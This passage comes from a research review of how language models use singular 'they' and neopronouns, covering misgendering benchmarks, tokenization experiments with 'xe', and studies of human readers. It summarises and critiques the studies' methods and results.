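| GPT-2 | 56.87 | 54.20 | −1.28 | −1.54 |
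| PHI-1.5 | 55.73 | 51.91 | −1.83 | −2.71 |
| RoBERTa-large | 60.15 | 49.04 | −0.50 | 0.22 |

All three models improved on CrowS-Pairs, but only RoBERTa improved on RedditBias. On a separate RedditBias test of stereotypes about LGBTQ people, GPT-2 and RoBERTa improved and PHI-1.5 got worse. When Bartl and Leavy measured how often the models completed sentences with hurtful words, the best results came from text with neutral nouns and the original pronouns. The experiment therefore gives only weak support for adding singular *they*.

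The rewritten text may be part of the reason. In one example, "He told newsmen at the scene" becomes "They told reporters at the scene". Without an earlier sentence about one person, *they* looks plural, a problem Lund and colleagues tried to avoid. Bartl and Leavy also did not test whether the models became better at using *they* for one person, so their experiment does not show whether such training helps people who use *they* as their pronoun.

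### Gender that language models add

General language models can also rewrite text in any style a user asks for, but they may change a person's gender in the process. To measure this, Kotek, Sonnenberg and colleagues at Apple had 100 native English speakers write 640 short texts, averaging 66 words, for *ProText* (2026). Each text refers to a person by a name, an occupation, a title such as *Mrs.* or a family term such as *husband*, and uses *he*, *she*, *they* or no pronoun for that person.

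The researchers' rule for a rewritten text allows a model to:

- use pronouns that match the gender cues in the original;
- use no pronouns;
- use gender-neutral pronouns.

It does not allow a model to:

- add a gendered pronoun that the original lacks, which counts as gendering;
- change a gendered noun or pronoun to a different gender, which counts as misgendering.

In late April 2025, they asked GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash to rewrite each text as journalism and, separately, to make it funnier. Another language model identified the pronouns in the results, and the researchers checked its output. When the original had *he* or *she*, the models misgendered the person in less than 5% of cases. When it had *they* or no pronoun, the models often added a gender, usually the stereotyped one, such as *she* for a nurse or *he* for a doctor. If the noun suggested neither gender, the models used *he*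 more often than *she*.

Even an explicit *they* did not always prevent this. In one text, the writer and a colleague named Jenny consistently call a Mrs. Thompson *they*. GPT-4o's news version used *she* for Mrs. Thompson but kept *they* in its quotation from Jenny. The models' output also reflected assumptions about couples. Where one text had Eli Thompson cooking dinner for "the husband", GPT-4o wrote that Eli had the table ready for "her husband".

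Gemini sometimes made singular *they* plural. One writer called a roofer and said "they came pretty quickly", but in Gemini's funny version "these guys" arrived. Another writer referred to a Mr. Jackson as *they*, and Gemini changed the name to "the Jacksons". In some texts, a single sentence is not enough to tell whether *they* is singular. In Hartmann's example, a Reddit user complains about "seeing them post on social media" when they have not answered an email, and only an earlier comment shows that *them* refers to one artist. The models in ProText are no longer current, and the best models in Hartmann's 2026 test were good at recognizing singular *they*. But those models had to label the pronoun, so the test does not show whether they would preserve it when rewriting a text.

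The figure of less than 5% excludes changes from *he* to *they*, because the rule allows neutral pronouns everywhere. Kotek and colleagues acknowledge that such a change can misgender someone who has stated a gendered pronoun. Gemini changed *he* to *they* for a florist, a hairdresser and a graphic designer. The researchers saw this only when the pronoun went against the occupation's stereotype or the occupation had none. These are a few examples rather than a measured rate, but they suggest that stereotypes can influence even a model's use of neutral language.

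Most of the texts involve only one person besides the writer, which makes them easier than the sentence about the coat. They also contain no neopronouns, because none of the 100 writers used any. Eight people who use neopronouns read the texts and confirmed that neopronouns could be automatically substituted for *they*. The verbs would then need the opposite correction, from *they are* to *ze is*.

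## Testing whether a model uses the pronouns it was told

When a text states a person's pronouns outright, a language model no longer has to guess them. Hossain, Dev and Singh (2023), in *MISGENDERED*, tested whether models then use the pronouns correctly. Each test item begins with a declaration, such as "Aamari's pronouns are xe/xem/xyr/xyrs/xemself", and continues with a short text about Aamari that has one gap. The model has to fill the gap. These are the items for the five forms of *xe*, with the choices of GPT-J, a model with about 6.7 billion parameters:

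| Form | Text with a gap | Correct | GPT-J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Aamari was very stoic. ___ rarely showed any emotion. | Xe | He |
| Object | Aamari needs your history book. Could you lend it to ___? | xem | her |
| Possessive before a noun | Please go to ___ book signing event next week. | xyr | their |
| Possessive alone | The beautiful photo here is ___. | xyrs | his |
| Reflexive | Aamari wants to drive ___ to work. | xemself | xemself |

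GPT-J got only the last one right, and its four mistakes came from three different sets of pronouns.

The researchers wrote ten such texts for each form. They combined the texts with 500 American first names, 11 sets of pronouns (*he*, *she*, *they* and eight neopronouns) and 14 ways of declaring pronouns, which made 3.8 million items. Some declarations listed all five forms and others as few as two, as in *xe/xem*. Half of the declarations put the pronouns in parentheses after the name.

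### Scoring two types of model in the same way

The study compared 19 models of two types. *Masked* models, such as T5, use the text on both sides of a gap to predict what belongs in it. Left-to-right models, such as GPT-J, predict each token from the tokens before it, so they would normally fill the gap without using the rest of the sentence.

Hossain and colleagues scored both types by *loss*, a number that is lower when a model assigns a text a higher probability. For T5, they computed the loss of filling the gap with each of the 11 pronouns. For a left-to-right model, they computed the loss of the whole text with each pronoun filled in. They took the pronoun with the lowest loss as the model's answer. For example, if the version with "lend it to her" had a loss of 2.0 and the one with "lend it to xem" a loss of 2.6, *her* would rank above *xem*.

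All 11 candidate pronouns have the same grammatical form. For "Could you lend it to ___?", they include *him*, *them* and *xem* but not *xe* or *xyr*. A model therefore cannot fail by choosing the wrong form or by writing something other than a pronoun. Random guessing would be right about 9% of the time.

### Results in 2023

Without any solved examples, the models were right 75.9% of the time for *he* and *she*, 34.2% for *they* and 7.7% for neopronouns. The score for neopronouns was slightly worse than guessing because the models favored familiar words. Among neopronouns, accuracy ranged from 18.1% for *thon* to 1.0% for *vi*, with *xe* at 14.1%. Even when the declaration listed all five forms, so that the model only had to copy the right one, accuracy for neopronouns averaged 9.4%. The way models split rare words into tokens may partly explain these low scores.

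The average for *they* combines very different results from different models. The smallest version of the OPT model was right 21.2% of the time, and the largest 94.2%.

Names also had a strong influence. The models used a declared *he* correctly for 92.1% of people with masculine names but only 34.7% of people with feminine names. For a declared *she*, the figures were 44.2% with masculine names and 91.4% with feminine ones. Despite the overall score of 75.9%, these models were therefore not safe for everyone who uses *he* or *she*. They would have misgendered a trans man who has kept a feminine name, or a non-binary person named Margaret who uses *he*, about two times in three.

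The researchers then put solved items in front of the question, with other names, texts and pronouns. This table gives the accuracy of three models with 0, 6 and 20 such examples:

| Model | *They*, 0 | *They*, 6 | *They*, 20 | Neopronouns, 0 | Neopronouns, 6 | Neopronouns, 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 33.4% | 66.6% | 51.1% | 6.7% | 45.4% | 30.5% |
| OPT | 94.2% | 67.9% | 68.6% | 11.9% | 38.8% | 31.8% |
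| LLaMA | 92.5% | 70.0% | 80.7% | 16.5% | 58.1% | 64.7% |

Examples helped all three models with neopronouns, though two of them did worse with 20 examples than with six. For *they*, examples lowered the accuracy of OPT and LLaMA. One possible explanation is that these two models had partly been choosing *they* by default, and examples with other pronouns weakened that tendency. A model that always answers *they*, whatever pronoun was declared, scores 100% on the items with *they*, so a score for one pronoun is hard to interpret without the scores for the others.

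### The same test two years later

In July 2025, *Do They Understand Them?* (Tang, Ding and colleagues, 2025) repeated the test with newer models, using an extended version called MISGENDERED+. The table shows accuracy without and with solved examples. The neopronoun column averages the published scores for the same eight sets as in 2023.

| Model | *He*, without | *He*, with | *They*, without | *They*, with | Neopronouns, without | Neopronouns, with |
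|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 96.3% | 93.3% | 98.2% | 99.4% | 96.8% | 97.9% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 90.2% | 86.4% | 99.1% | 96.3% | 97.8% | 99.7% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 87.3% | 80.3% | 94.2% | 98.4% | 73.9% | 94.3% |
| Qwen-Turbo | 88.8% | 76.3% | 64.4% | 79.4% | 61.8% | 71.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 21.0% | 77.9% | 24.0% | 99.7% | 30.7% | 89.1% |

When given no examples, GPT-4o and Claude 4 Sonnet scored between 92.9% and 100% on every neopronoun. This is far above the 7.7% scored by the 2023 models, which were much smaller. Both models have since had successors, but scores this close to 100% leave little room for the test to show whether newer models are better.

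Claude 4 Sonnet was less accurate with *he* than with *xe*, which it got right every time. Examples made the results for *he* worse for four of the five models. Models have improved with neopronouns but still make mistakes with older pronouns. The scores alone do not show what the models answered instead.

Tang and colleagues suggest that DeepSeek-V3 scored poorly because its training data contained less English and fewer non-binary pronouns. That could explain its 1.2% on *vi*, but hardly its 21.0% on *he*, one of the most common words in English. Its score for *he* rose to 77.9% when it was given a few solved items, which could not have taught it English grammar but could have shown it how to answer. The researchers used the models through their companies' programming interfaces, so a model presumably had to write its answer, whereas the researchers in 2023 compared the losses of 11 ready-made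 options. A model that writes out the whole sentence or adds an explanation may fail a test of written answers even if it uses the right pronoun. DeepSeek-V3 also averaged 95.1% on the study's second task, where the instructions asked for a single letter.

Written answers may also mix grammatical errors with gender errors. Qwen-Turbo correctly filled 91.2% of the gaps for a subject form but only 34.2% of the gaps for a standalone possessive. If it wrote *xyr* where *xyrs* was correct, it made a grammatical mistake without misgendering anyone.

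### Guessing a gender from a pronoun

The second task in MISGENDERED+ reverses the question. The model reads a text such as "Alex was very emotional. Xe cried loudly and often" and chooses Alex's most likely gender from male, female and non-binary. The answer key lists male for *he*, female for *she* and non-binary for any neopronoun. The dataset has 19,800 items, many of which pair a pronoun with a name that suggests another gender, but it has no separate category for *they*.

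The answer key conflicts with the study that Tang's group set out to extend. In that study, Hossain and colleagues warn that nobody can infer a person's gender from their pronouns, and that even someone who uses *xe* may be a man or a woman.

The question asks only for the most likely gender, so the key's answer for *he*, "male", is reasonable. If 1% of American adults are non-binary and 40% of those accept *he*, as in the Gender Census, then non-binary people who accept *he* make up about 0.4% of adults, while men make up nearly half. "Male" would then be right about 99 times in 100. For *xe*, "non-binary" is probably also the best answer, but the Gender Census cannot confirm this because it excludes people who are simply men or women.

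A guess about someone's gender may be likely to be right and still be inappropriate for software to make. The first of the five requirements that Lauscher and colleagues proposed was that a program should not assume a person's identity, but this task rewards a model for doing so. To write about Alex, a program needs Alex's pronouns, which the text supplies, but does not need a gender label. The task also offers no option such as "the text does not say", so a cautious model can only lose points.

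This makes some low scores hard to interpret. When a text used *he* for a person with a feminine name, Claude 4 Sonnet gave the expected answer, "male", in only 41.7% of cases. It may have ignored the pronoun and gone by the name, which would be a fault. It may also have chosen "non-binary" because the name and the pronoun suggested different genders, which is no worse a guess than the expected answer. A better question would be which pronouns Alex uses. One passage of the paper describes the task this way, but the sample questions are about gender.

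### Letting the model write

People mostly use language models to write text and seldom to fill a gap in a sentence. Kotek and colleagues make this point about earlier tests in general and consider them poorly suited to studying what models generate.

Ovalle, Jaggers and colleagues (2023), in *I'm fully who I am*, therefore gave models the beginning of a text to continue. Their dataset, TANGO, has 2,880 openings, 480 for each of *he*, *she*, *they*, *xe*, *ey* and *fae*. They are based on sentences from the Nonbinary Wiki, a reference site about non-binary people, such as "Casey is an American actor and they are known for their roles". Each opening refers to a person by a feminine, masculine or neutral name, or only by a description such as "the cellist in my orchestra".

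The researchers scored each continuation automatically by checking whether its first pronoun belonged to the same set as the one in the opening. They had first tried coreference systems, which often failed to connect *they* and neopronouns to the person. The simpler rule works only if the continuation mentions nobody else, so the researchers had crowd workers check it on 1,200 continuations. The rule's results matched the majority judgment of the workers in 85% to 95% of cases, depending on the model. The workers also made mistakes, misjudging 45% of the neopronouns in a trial task before training and 17% afterwards.

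The workers judged that GPT-2 used the right pronouns in 82% of continuations for people who use *he* or *she*, 46% for *they* and 10% for neopronouns. A small version of OPT scored 61% for neopronouns, but this was misleading because it often just repeated the opening, including the pronouns. The workers' low ratings for coherence revealed the problem. In a separate test, the first version of ChatGPT scored 96% for *he* and *she*, 95% for *they* and 74% for neopronouns.

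Open-ended text also revealed errors that a fill-in-the-gap test cannot detect. When the older models wrote *fae* as a subject form, they put *the* or *a* before it 43% of the time, treating it as the noun meaning fairies. ChatGPT almost never did this with neopronouns.

The older models also used *they* more consistently for a person identified by a description, such as "the cellist in my orchestra", than for a named person. The difference was negligible for one model, but for another the share of correct continuations rose from 22% with neutral names to 67% with descriptions. Many English speakers likewise resist *they* most after a proper name. The models therefore do worse for the people most likely to use *they* as their own pronoun and to appear by name.

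### An index of seven measures

Shan, Diana and Zhou (2025), in *Gender Inclusivity Fairness Index (GIFI)*, used openings from TANGO in a broader test of 22 models. Their index is the average of seven scores, only one of which measures whether a model uses the pronouns it was given. Some of the others measure how much changing the pronoun affects the tone, toxicity and content of a model's text and its accuracy at mathematics. The rest measure which pronouns the model chooses for people with various occupations, hobbies and traits.

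For the pronoun score, the researchers adapted 200 openings to the 11 sets of pronouns in MISGENDERED and had the models continue them. Claude 4 Sonnet had the highest average accuracy, at 75%, followed by GPT-4o at 73%. GPT-2 averaged 22%.

These figures are much lower than the same two models' scores on MISGENDERED+, for at least two reasons. One is that a continuation without any pronoun counts as a failure. For an opening about an auditor who will read a book "by emself", GPT-4o wrote that the auditor would "provide feedback independently", which doesn't misgender the auditor. Nearly half of Gemini 1.5 Pro's continuations had no pronouns, which explains much of its low score.

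The other reason is that the openings use a pronoun without declaring it. One opening described Sophia as "best known for his book". Claude 4 Sonnet changed *his* to *her* and continued with *she*. A human editor might also have taken *his* for a typing error, but if Sophia uses *he*, the model misgendered him by changing a correct sentence. An explicit declaration, as in MISGENDERED, rules out a typing error and makes the task easier.

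According to an appendix to the paper, even the best models rarely exceed 50% on neopronouns, but the averages contradict this. Claude 4 Sonnet's overall accuracy was 75%. Even if it had been right every time for *he*, *she* and *they*, it would have had to average about 66% on the other eight sets to reach that figure. The appendix mentions 20 models instead of 22, so the passage may predate the newest results.

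The formula that turns the 11 accuracies into one score has a more serious problem. It is

score = 1 / (1 + σ/μ)

where μ is the average of the 11 accuracies and σ is their standard deviation. A model that is right 10% of the time for every pronoun has a σ of zero and therefore gets a perfect 1. So does a model that is right 100% of the time. Shan and colleagues intended the score to reflect accuracy as well as consistency, but doubling every accuracy doubles both σ and μ and leaves the result unchanged. The accuracies themselves are more informative.

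Averaging the seven scores can also hide how well a model handles given pronouns. Claude 4 Sonnet handles them better than the older and smaller Claude 3 Haiku, but has a lower index (0.67 compared with 0.71). One cause is the score for occupations, which is highest when a model uses *he*, *she* and the eight neopronouns equally often. The researchers left *they* out of this calculation because the models used it so often. A model therefore does not raise its score by following Lauscher and colleagues' recommendation to use *they* for a doctor whose gender and pronouns nobody has mentioned.

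### Two tests of the same model

The 97% and 73% figures for GPT-4o come from different studies with different items. A fairer comparison would give a model the same items in both formats. Subramonian, Gautam and colleagues (2025) did this in *Agree to Disagree?* with six models with downloadable weights, from the Llama, OLMo and Mixtral families. They used items with *he*, *she*, *they* and *xe* from MISGENDERED, TANGO and a third dataset, RUFF, whose full version also includes texts with several people.

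They turned a gap item into a writing task by cutting the text off just before the gap and letting the model continue for 50 tokens. To do the reverse, they removed the pronoun from a continuation that a model had written for TANGO and checked which of the four pronouns made the text most probable. Each item then had two results, one based on probability and one on generated text.

The two verdicts conflicted for 20.2% of items, and for 24.2% of those with *xe*. Even two unrelated tests can agree on about 80% of items. If a model passes 90% of the items in each format, and passing in one format is independent of passing in the other, the verdicts match in 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of cases.

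The researchers therefore also computed a correlation, which is 0 for unrelated verdicts and 1 for identical ones. For MISGENDERED, it was between −0.05 and 0.18 for every model and pronoun where they could compute it. Whether a model filled the gap correctly barely predicted whether it would use the right pronoun when it continued the same text. For TANGO, the correlations were between 0.40 and 0.76. These are probably higher partly because the gap items came from the models' own continuations, so the two verdicts were not independent.

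One cause of the conflicts is the way models write. A gap test asks only which pronoun is the most probable, while a model that generates text picks its words partly at random, according to their probabilities. Suppose the next word is a pronoun, and the model gives *xe* 60% of the probability, *they* 30% and *he* 10%. If the words after the gap don't change the order, it passes the gap test every time. When writing, it still chooses a wrong pronoun in 40% of cases. In general, if the favorite is the correct pronoun, the share of wrong choices is

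1 − (probability of the favorite) / (total probability of all the pronouns)

Another cause is that the sentence after the gap may be one the model would never have written. The model might have begun with "Aamari" instead of a pronoun, or moved on to another subject.

### What people noticed in 2,400 continuations

Two of the researchers, both experts on English pronouns, then read 2,400 continuations of items from MISGENDERED and RUFF. On a sample of 200 that both read, they agreed about the pronouns 96% of the time. They found several kinds of error in the automatic verdicts, which rely on the first pronoun, as in TANGO. Some continuations began with the right pronoun but misgendered the person later. In others, the first pronoun referred to someone else.

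Models also often avoided pronouns by repeating the name or occupation. The larger Llama model did this especially for people who use *xe*, but used the other pronouns correctly. The automatic scoring counts a text without pronouns as correct, whereas GIFI counts it as a failure. Neither rule suits everyone, because some people are happy for others to avoid pronouns, but a model that writes "Aamari" five times in a paragraph and uses *she* for Maria treats the two people differently.

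Pronoun counts miss other gendered words. When the prompt gave Elizabeth's pronouns as *he/him/his*, some models still generated "Elizabeth is a girl". Such additions were more common with MISGENDERED, which uses personal names, than with RUFF, which uses occupations. Subramonian and colleagues point out that whether such a statement is misgendering depends on the person, because some people who use *he* call themselves girls.

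The readers also noticed pronouns spreading from one person to another within a text, though they did not count these cases. A doctor who used *she* tended to have a patient who used *she*, and one programmer who used *xe* had a boss who also used *xe*. Such a text would pass a test that checks only one person's pronouns.

### What a high template score means

A model that scores above 95% on MISGENDERED+ can take a declared set of pronouns, connect it with the right person and choose the correct form in the next sentence. This is an improvement on most models from 2023, which could not do this for neopronouns. A company whose model passes such a test cannot say that *xe* is too unusual for the model to learn.

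The score is weak evidence of how a model uses pronouns in longer text, because each item has only one person and one gap, and the declaration comes immediately before the text with the gap. Each item also has only one set of pronouns, so the test leaves out everyone who uses more than one. Hossain and colleagues warn that a model may misgender people even if their test doesn't detect it.

A low score needs checking too. The model may be unable to do the task, as with most of the models of 2023, or it may only have answered in an unexpected format, as was probably the case with DeepSeek-V3. Reading a few dozen wrong answers would usually show which explanation is right.

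Subramonian and colleagues recommend choosing a test that resembles the way people will use the model. If an employer's software inserts pronouns into a standard contract, a gap test is close to the real task. If a chatbot writes a reference letter for Alex, someone has to read whole letters and check gendered words such as *girl* as well as pronouns.

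## Why new pronouns are hard for models to learn

Most of the language models that Hossain and colleagues tested in 2023 failed with *xe* even when the prompt listed all five of its forms. The researchers suspected that neopronouns were too rare in the training text. In English Wikipedia, for example, *xe* makes up about one token in a million and is usually not a pronoun.

Rare pronouns can be hard for a model to learn for two reasons. The model gets few examples of how they work, and the *tokenizer*, the program that divides text into tokens, may cut them into pieces before the model processes them.

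### How byte-pair encoding splits rare words

A model has a fixed vocabulary, often of about 50,000 tokens, and has to build all other words from pieces. Many developers choose the vocabulary with *byte-pair encoding*, which *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units* (2015) adapted from a method for compressing data. It works as follows:

1. Start with single characters as tokens.
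2. Count how often each pair of neighboring tokens occurs inside words.
3. Merge the most frequent pair into a new token.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the vocabulary reaches the planned size.

Suppose a tiny collection of text contains *her* ten times, *she* six times, *gem* three times and *xem* once. The pair *h* + *e* occurs 16 times, in *her*, and *she*, so it merges first. Five merges give this result (the real method also marks where words end):

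| Merge | Count | her | she | gem | xem |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | h, e, r | s, h, e | g, e, m | x, e, m |
| 1: h + e | 16 | he, r | s, he | g, e, m | x, e, m |
| 2: he + r | 10 | her | s, he | g, e, m | x, e, m |
| 3: s + he | 6 | her | she | g, e, m | x, e, m |
| 4: e + m | 4 | her | she | g, em | x, em |
| 5: g + em | 3 | her | she | gem | x, em |

If the vocabulary is now full, *her* is one token and *xem* is two. A sixth merge would make *xem* one token, but in a real collection thousands of more frequent pairs come first. The method merges pairs by frequency alone, so it keeps *gem* whole and splits *xem*, although a pronoun matters more to the grammar of a sentence.

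Ovalle, Mehrabi and colleagues (2023), in *Tokenization Matters*, examined how a real tokenizer treats pronouns. Ovalle had earlier led the work on TANGO. The tokenizer belongs to Pythia, a family of freely available language models, and a plus sign in this table marks a split:

| Form | he | xe | ey | ve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | he | xe | ey | ve |
| Object | him | x + em | em | ver |
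| Possessive before a noun | his | x + ir | ei + r | vis |
| Possessive alone | his | x + irs | e + irs | vis |
| Reflexive | him + self | x + ir + self | em + self | vers + elf |
| Average number of tokens | 1.2 | 2.0 | 1.6 | 1.2 |

Nine sets of neopronouns averaged 1.87 tokens per form. A neopronoun can still be a single token by chance, as with *ve*, whose forms *ver* and *vis* are common pieces of other words.

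Splitting may make a word harder to learn because its pieces also belong to other words. A model has one vector for *x*, which it uses for *xem*, algebra and terms such as *X-ray*. The later layers have to use the context to identify *x* followed by *em* as a pronoun. *A Bayesian account of pronoun and neopronoun acquisition* (2025) notes a related problem in tokenizers with hand-written rules, which still do not handle the title *Mx.* flexibly.

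### Grammatical errors with xe

Ovalle and colleagues suspected that models misgender people who use *xe* partly because they do not treat it as a pronoun at all. They tested four Pythia models, with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, on items like those in MISGENDERED, and measured three things:

- **Accuracy:** how often the model gave the declared pronoun a higher probability than other pronouns of the same form.
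- **Wrong form:** how often it preferred an ungrammatical form of the right pronoun, as in "Hers went to the store".
- **Extra word:** how often it preferred a version with a word such as *the* or *those* before the pronoun, as in "the fan asked the xem for an autograph".

The smallest model was 96.8% accurate for *he*, 71.6% for *she* and 0.7% for *xe*. It chose the wrong form of *xe* in 78.6% of cases, compared with 8.3% for *he*. It also preferred an extra word before *xe* in 85.0% of cases, compared with 23.9% for *he*. The largest model did no better with *xe*.

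Accuracy fell as either kind of grammatical error rose, with correlations between −0.45 and −0.63. Misgendering and bad grammar therefore occur together, but the correlations don't show that splitting causes them. *Xe* is much rarer than *he* and *she* and is also split into more pieces, and either difference could cause both problems.

### Giving xe whole tokens

To directly test the effect of splitting, the researchers added whole tokens for forms such as *xem* and *xir* to the vocabulary. Each new token began as a vector of random numbers, so the models still had to learn what it meant. To teach them, the researchers used 462,345 Wikipedia biographies that contained *he* or *she*, and changed between 10% and 50% of these pronouns to *xe*.

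They also tried two ways of training, adjusting either the whole model or only the *word layer*, the list of vectors that represent the tokens, while leaving the later layers unchanged. The idea behind the second was that the model had already learned how English pronouns behave and only had to learn that *xem* is one of them. Training only the word layer took about a fifth less time.

These are the results for the smallest model when 10% of the pronouns were *xe*:

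| Training | Tokens for xe | Accuracy, he | Accuracy, she | Accuracy, xe | Wrong form of xe | Extra word before xe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Split | 96.8% | 71.6% | 0.7% | 78.6% | 85.0% |
| Whole model | Split | 89.6% | 86.1% | 14.5% | 60.0% | 89.5% |
| Whole model | Whole | 94.8% | 83.5% | 37.8% | 56.9% | 27.0% |
| Word layer | Split | 86.5% | 72.9% | 16.8% | 70.5% | 65.4% |
| Word layer | Whole | 85.0% | 72.2% | 53.6% | 60.5% | 34.8% |

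Whole tokens more than doubled the accuracy for *xe* with either kind of training. They also greatly reduced the number of extra words, so the model was treating *xe* less like a noun. But the model still chose the wrong form more than half the time. It would use *xe* pronouns for a user named Skyler more often than before, but would frequently write sentences such as "I called xir", where *xem* is correct.

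The three larger models also did better with whole tokens. The two smaller models learned *xe* best when only the word layer changed, while the two larger ones learned it best when the whole model changed. The model with 410 million parameters had the highest accuracy at this level, 56.2%.

The paper's summary reports an improvement from 14.1% to 58.4%, both for the smallest model with 50% *xe*. This comparison combines two changes, because the first figure comes from training the whole model with split tokens and the second from training the word layer with whole tokens. After training, the better model's accuracy had also fallen from 96.8% to 77.5% for *he* and from 71.6% to 58.2% for *she*. Ovalle and colleagues consider some loss for common pronouns acceptable if it helps the group that is worst off, but a model that misgenders two in five women who have stated their pronouns would not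 be fit for use.

### How much is splitting and how much is rarity?

We cannot tell from rankings of pronouns by difficulty whether models struggle with new pronouns because they are rare or because tokenizers split them. Shan and colleagues found that most models did best with *he* and *she*, then *they*, then *xe*, *ze* and *ey*, and worst with *ae*, *co*, *e*, *thon* and *vi*. Both explanations predict roughly this order, because tokenizers are most likely to split the rarest pronouns.

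Ovalle's experiment is more informative because it varied the tokens and the amount of *xe* separately. The table shows the smallest model's accuracy for *xe* as its share of the pronouns in the training text increased:

| Training and tokens | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole model, split | 14.5% | 13.7% | 13.9% | 10.0% | 14.1% |
| Whole model, whole | 37.8% | 36.0% | 32.4% | 26.8% | 26.7% |
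| Word layer, split | 16.8% | 18.1% | 18.5% | 18.2% | 18.5% |
| Word layer, whole | 53.6% | 48.0% | 45.5% | 48.4% | 58.4% |

Under these conditions, splitting *xe* into several tokens clearly did harm. With the same text, keeping the pronoun as a single token improved results at every amount of *xe*. When it was split, five times as many examples brought almost no improvement.

The experiment is less informative about the effect of rarity in ordinary text. Even the 10% level contains tens of thousands of instances of *xe*, a far larger share than in ordinary text. Going from no added examples to that level raised accuracy from 0.7% to 14.5%, but the researchers did not test what a model learns from ten or a hundred examples. Since a tokenizer splits words because they are rare, the effects of rarity and splitting are hard to separate outside controlled experiments.

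A new token joins the pieces and also gives the word a fresh vector, without the old associations of *x* and *em*. Those associations may be the real problem, and even a word that isn't split can have them. In German, *GRUFF* (2026) found much lower scores for the neopronoun *en* than for *xier*, perhaps because *en* also occurs inside a great many other words.

Later models show that splitting can be overcome. Tang and colleagues still list tokenization among the difficulties with neopronouns, but in their 2025 tests two large commercial models scored above 90% on all eight sets, presumably without special tokens for pronouns. More training text and more parameters seem to have made up for the splitting, which the small Pythia models could not handle. Splitting may still matter for programs that run on a phone.

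### Swedish hen in readers and in models

A new pronoun can become more common over time. Swedish linguists discussed *hen*, a gender-neutral alternative to *han* ("he") and *hon* ("she"), as early as the 1960s. LGBTQ communities adopted it in the 2010s, a children's book brought it to wide attention in 2012, and the Swedish Academy added it to its official word list in 2015. According to *Beyond She and He*, *hen* was controversial at first but gradually won public acceptance, and its use has increased dramatically, especially among younger people.

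Opponents argued that *hen* was hard to read. Vergoossen, Pärnamets and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Are New Gender-Neutral Pronouns Difficult to Process in Reading?* by tracking the eye movements of 120 people as they read 48 pairs of sentences. In one pair, a 70-year-old vacuums the living room floor in the first sentence, and *han* or *hen* is expecting visitors in the second. Studies of this kind have found that readers slow down slightly on the words after *hen*, with no apparent loss of understanding.

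Brandl, Cui and Søgaard (2022), in *How Conservative are Language Models?*, gave the sentences from this experiment to a Swedish version of BERT and translated them into Danish and English for two other versions. They had no human readers for Danish or English, so their comparison with people applies only to Swedish.

They measured *perplexity*, which is higher when a model finds a text less probable. For a text with n words, it is

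perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n)

where each p is the probability that the model gives to one word. If every word has a probability of 0.1, the perplexity is 10. If every word has a probability of 0.05, it is 20.

When *hen* replaced gendered pronouns in Swedish sentences, perplexity was 1.80 times as high. In English, it was 1.49 times as high with *they* and 2.37 times as high with *xe*. In Danish, it was 1.21 times as high with *de* ("they") and 3.35 times as high with the neopronoun *høn*. Brandl and colleagues conclude that language models, unlike people, have trouble with gender-neutral pronouns.

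That contrast is weaker than it sounds. A model that predicts words well should give *hen* a lower probability than *han* as long as people write *hen* less often, so some extra perplexity reflects accurate prediction. Reading time and perplexity are also different measures, and the researchers found no meaningful correlation between the models' results and the readers' eye movements.

In the same study, the vector for *hen* in the first layer of the Swedish BERT was about as far from the other pronouns as the vector for *bok* ("book") was. By the middle layers it had moved close to *han* and *hon*, so the model did use context to identify *hen* as a pronoun. In a task that involved judging whether one sentence follows from another, replacing gendered pronouns with gender-neutral ones usually changed accuracy about as little as replacing periods with exclamation marks. The exception was *høn*,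 which lowered one model's accuracy from 80.2% to 75.5%.

Coreference depends much more on pronouns. An English system resolved 43.8% of the Winogender sentences with *he*, 27.9% of those with *they* and none with *xe*. A Danish system's F1 fell only from 0.64 to 0.62 with *høn*, but the texts also contained many references by name or noun, so the score could hide many failures on the pronoun.

Brandl and colleagues warn that such models could slow the adoption of gender-neutral pronouns. They did not test this, and *hen* spread in Swedish anyway. The risk may be greater now that so many people write with the help of language models.

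### English readers and unfamiliar pronouns

*Hen* had been in the official word list for about five years when the eye-tracking study came out. English neopronouns have had no such support, and people have difficulty with them too. For the 2022 dissertation *From Ey to Ze*, Callaway tested 90 people online. A third were non-binary, a third knew a non-binary person, and a third did not.

The participants read short passages adapted from an Agatha Christie novel, one word at a time, pressing a key to see the next word. Each passage referred to a person with *he* or *she*, *they*, *it*, a neopronoun (*ey*, *xe* or *ze*), or an invented set such as *po/na/ki/ep/ud*. In a second task, participants studied a set of pronouns and then filled the gaps in a story from memory.

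| Pronouns | Extra reading time per pronoun | Wrong answers in writing |
|---|---|---|
| he or she | – | 2.5% |
| they or it | 55 milliseconds | 10.6% for *they*, 8.0% for *it* |
| ey, xe or ze | 164 milliseconds | 25.3% |
| Invented sets | 300 milliseconds | 55.3% |

The 55-millisecond difference was not statistically significant, and Callaway concludes that *they* was as easy to read as *he* or *she*. But the 95% confidence interval ran from 56 milliseconds faster to 165 slower, so *they* could still be moderately slower to read. People read at home, where distractions were not controlled, and the statistical model explained only about 7% of the variation in reading times. The participants were also younger than average and mostly LGBTQ. The evidence that neopronouns slow reading is stronger, since their interval ran from 44 to 284 milliseconds slower.

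Writing mistakes differed by pronoun. With *they*, the most common was using another pronoun, such as *he*. Callaway suggests this was resistance rather than forgetting, because it happened less often with neopronouns. With *ey*, *xe* and *ze*, most people tried to use the right set but chose the wrong form, as the Pythia models did. Those who were more familiar with non-binary people and more accepting of them made fewer writing mistakes but read no faster.

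People learned neopronouns far better than the invented sets, although many participants had never seen either. Neopronouns follow English patterns. All the forms of *xe* begin with the same letter, and *xem* and *xemself* end like *them* and *themself*. The forms of *po/na/ki/ep/ud* have nothing in common, so people have to memorize each one separately. After studying briefly, participants correctly filled about three quarters of the neopronoun gaps. The tasks are too different for a direct comparison with Pythia, but people clearly need far fewer examples.

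### Adding altered sentences to the training text

If models learn too little about a pronoun because it is rare, developers can use *data augmentation*, which means adding artificial examples to the training text. In this case, they take existing sentences and replace the pronouns.

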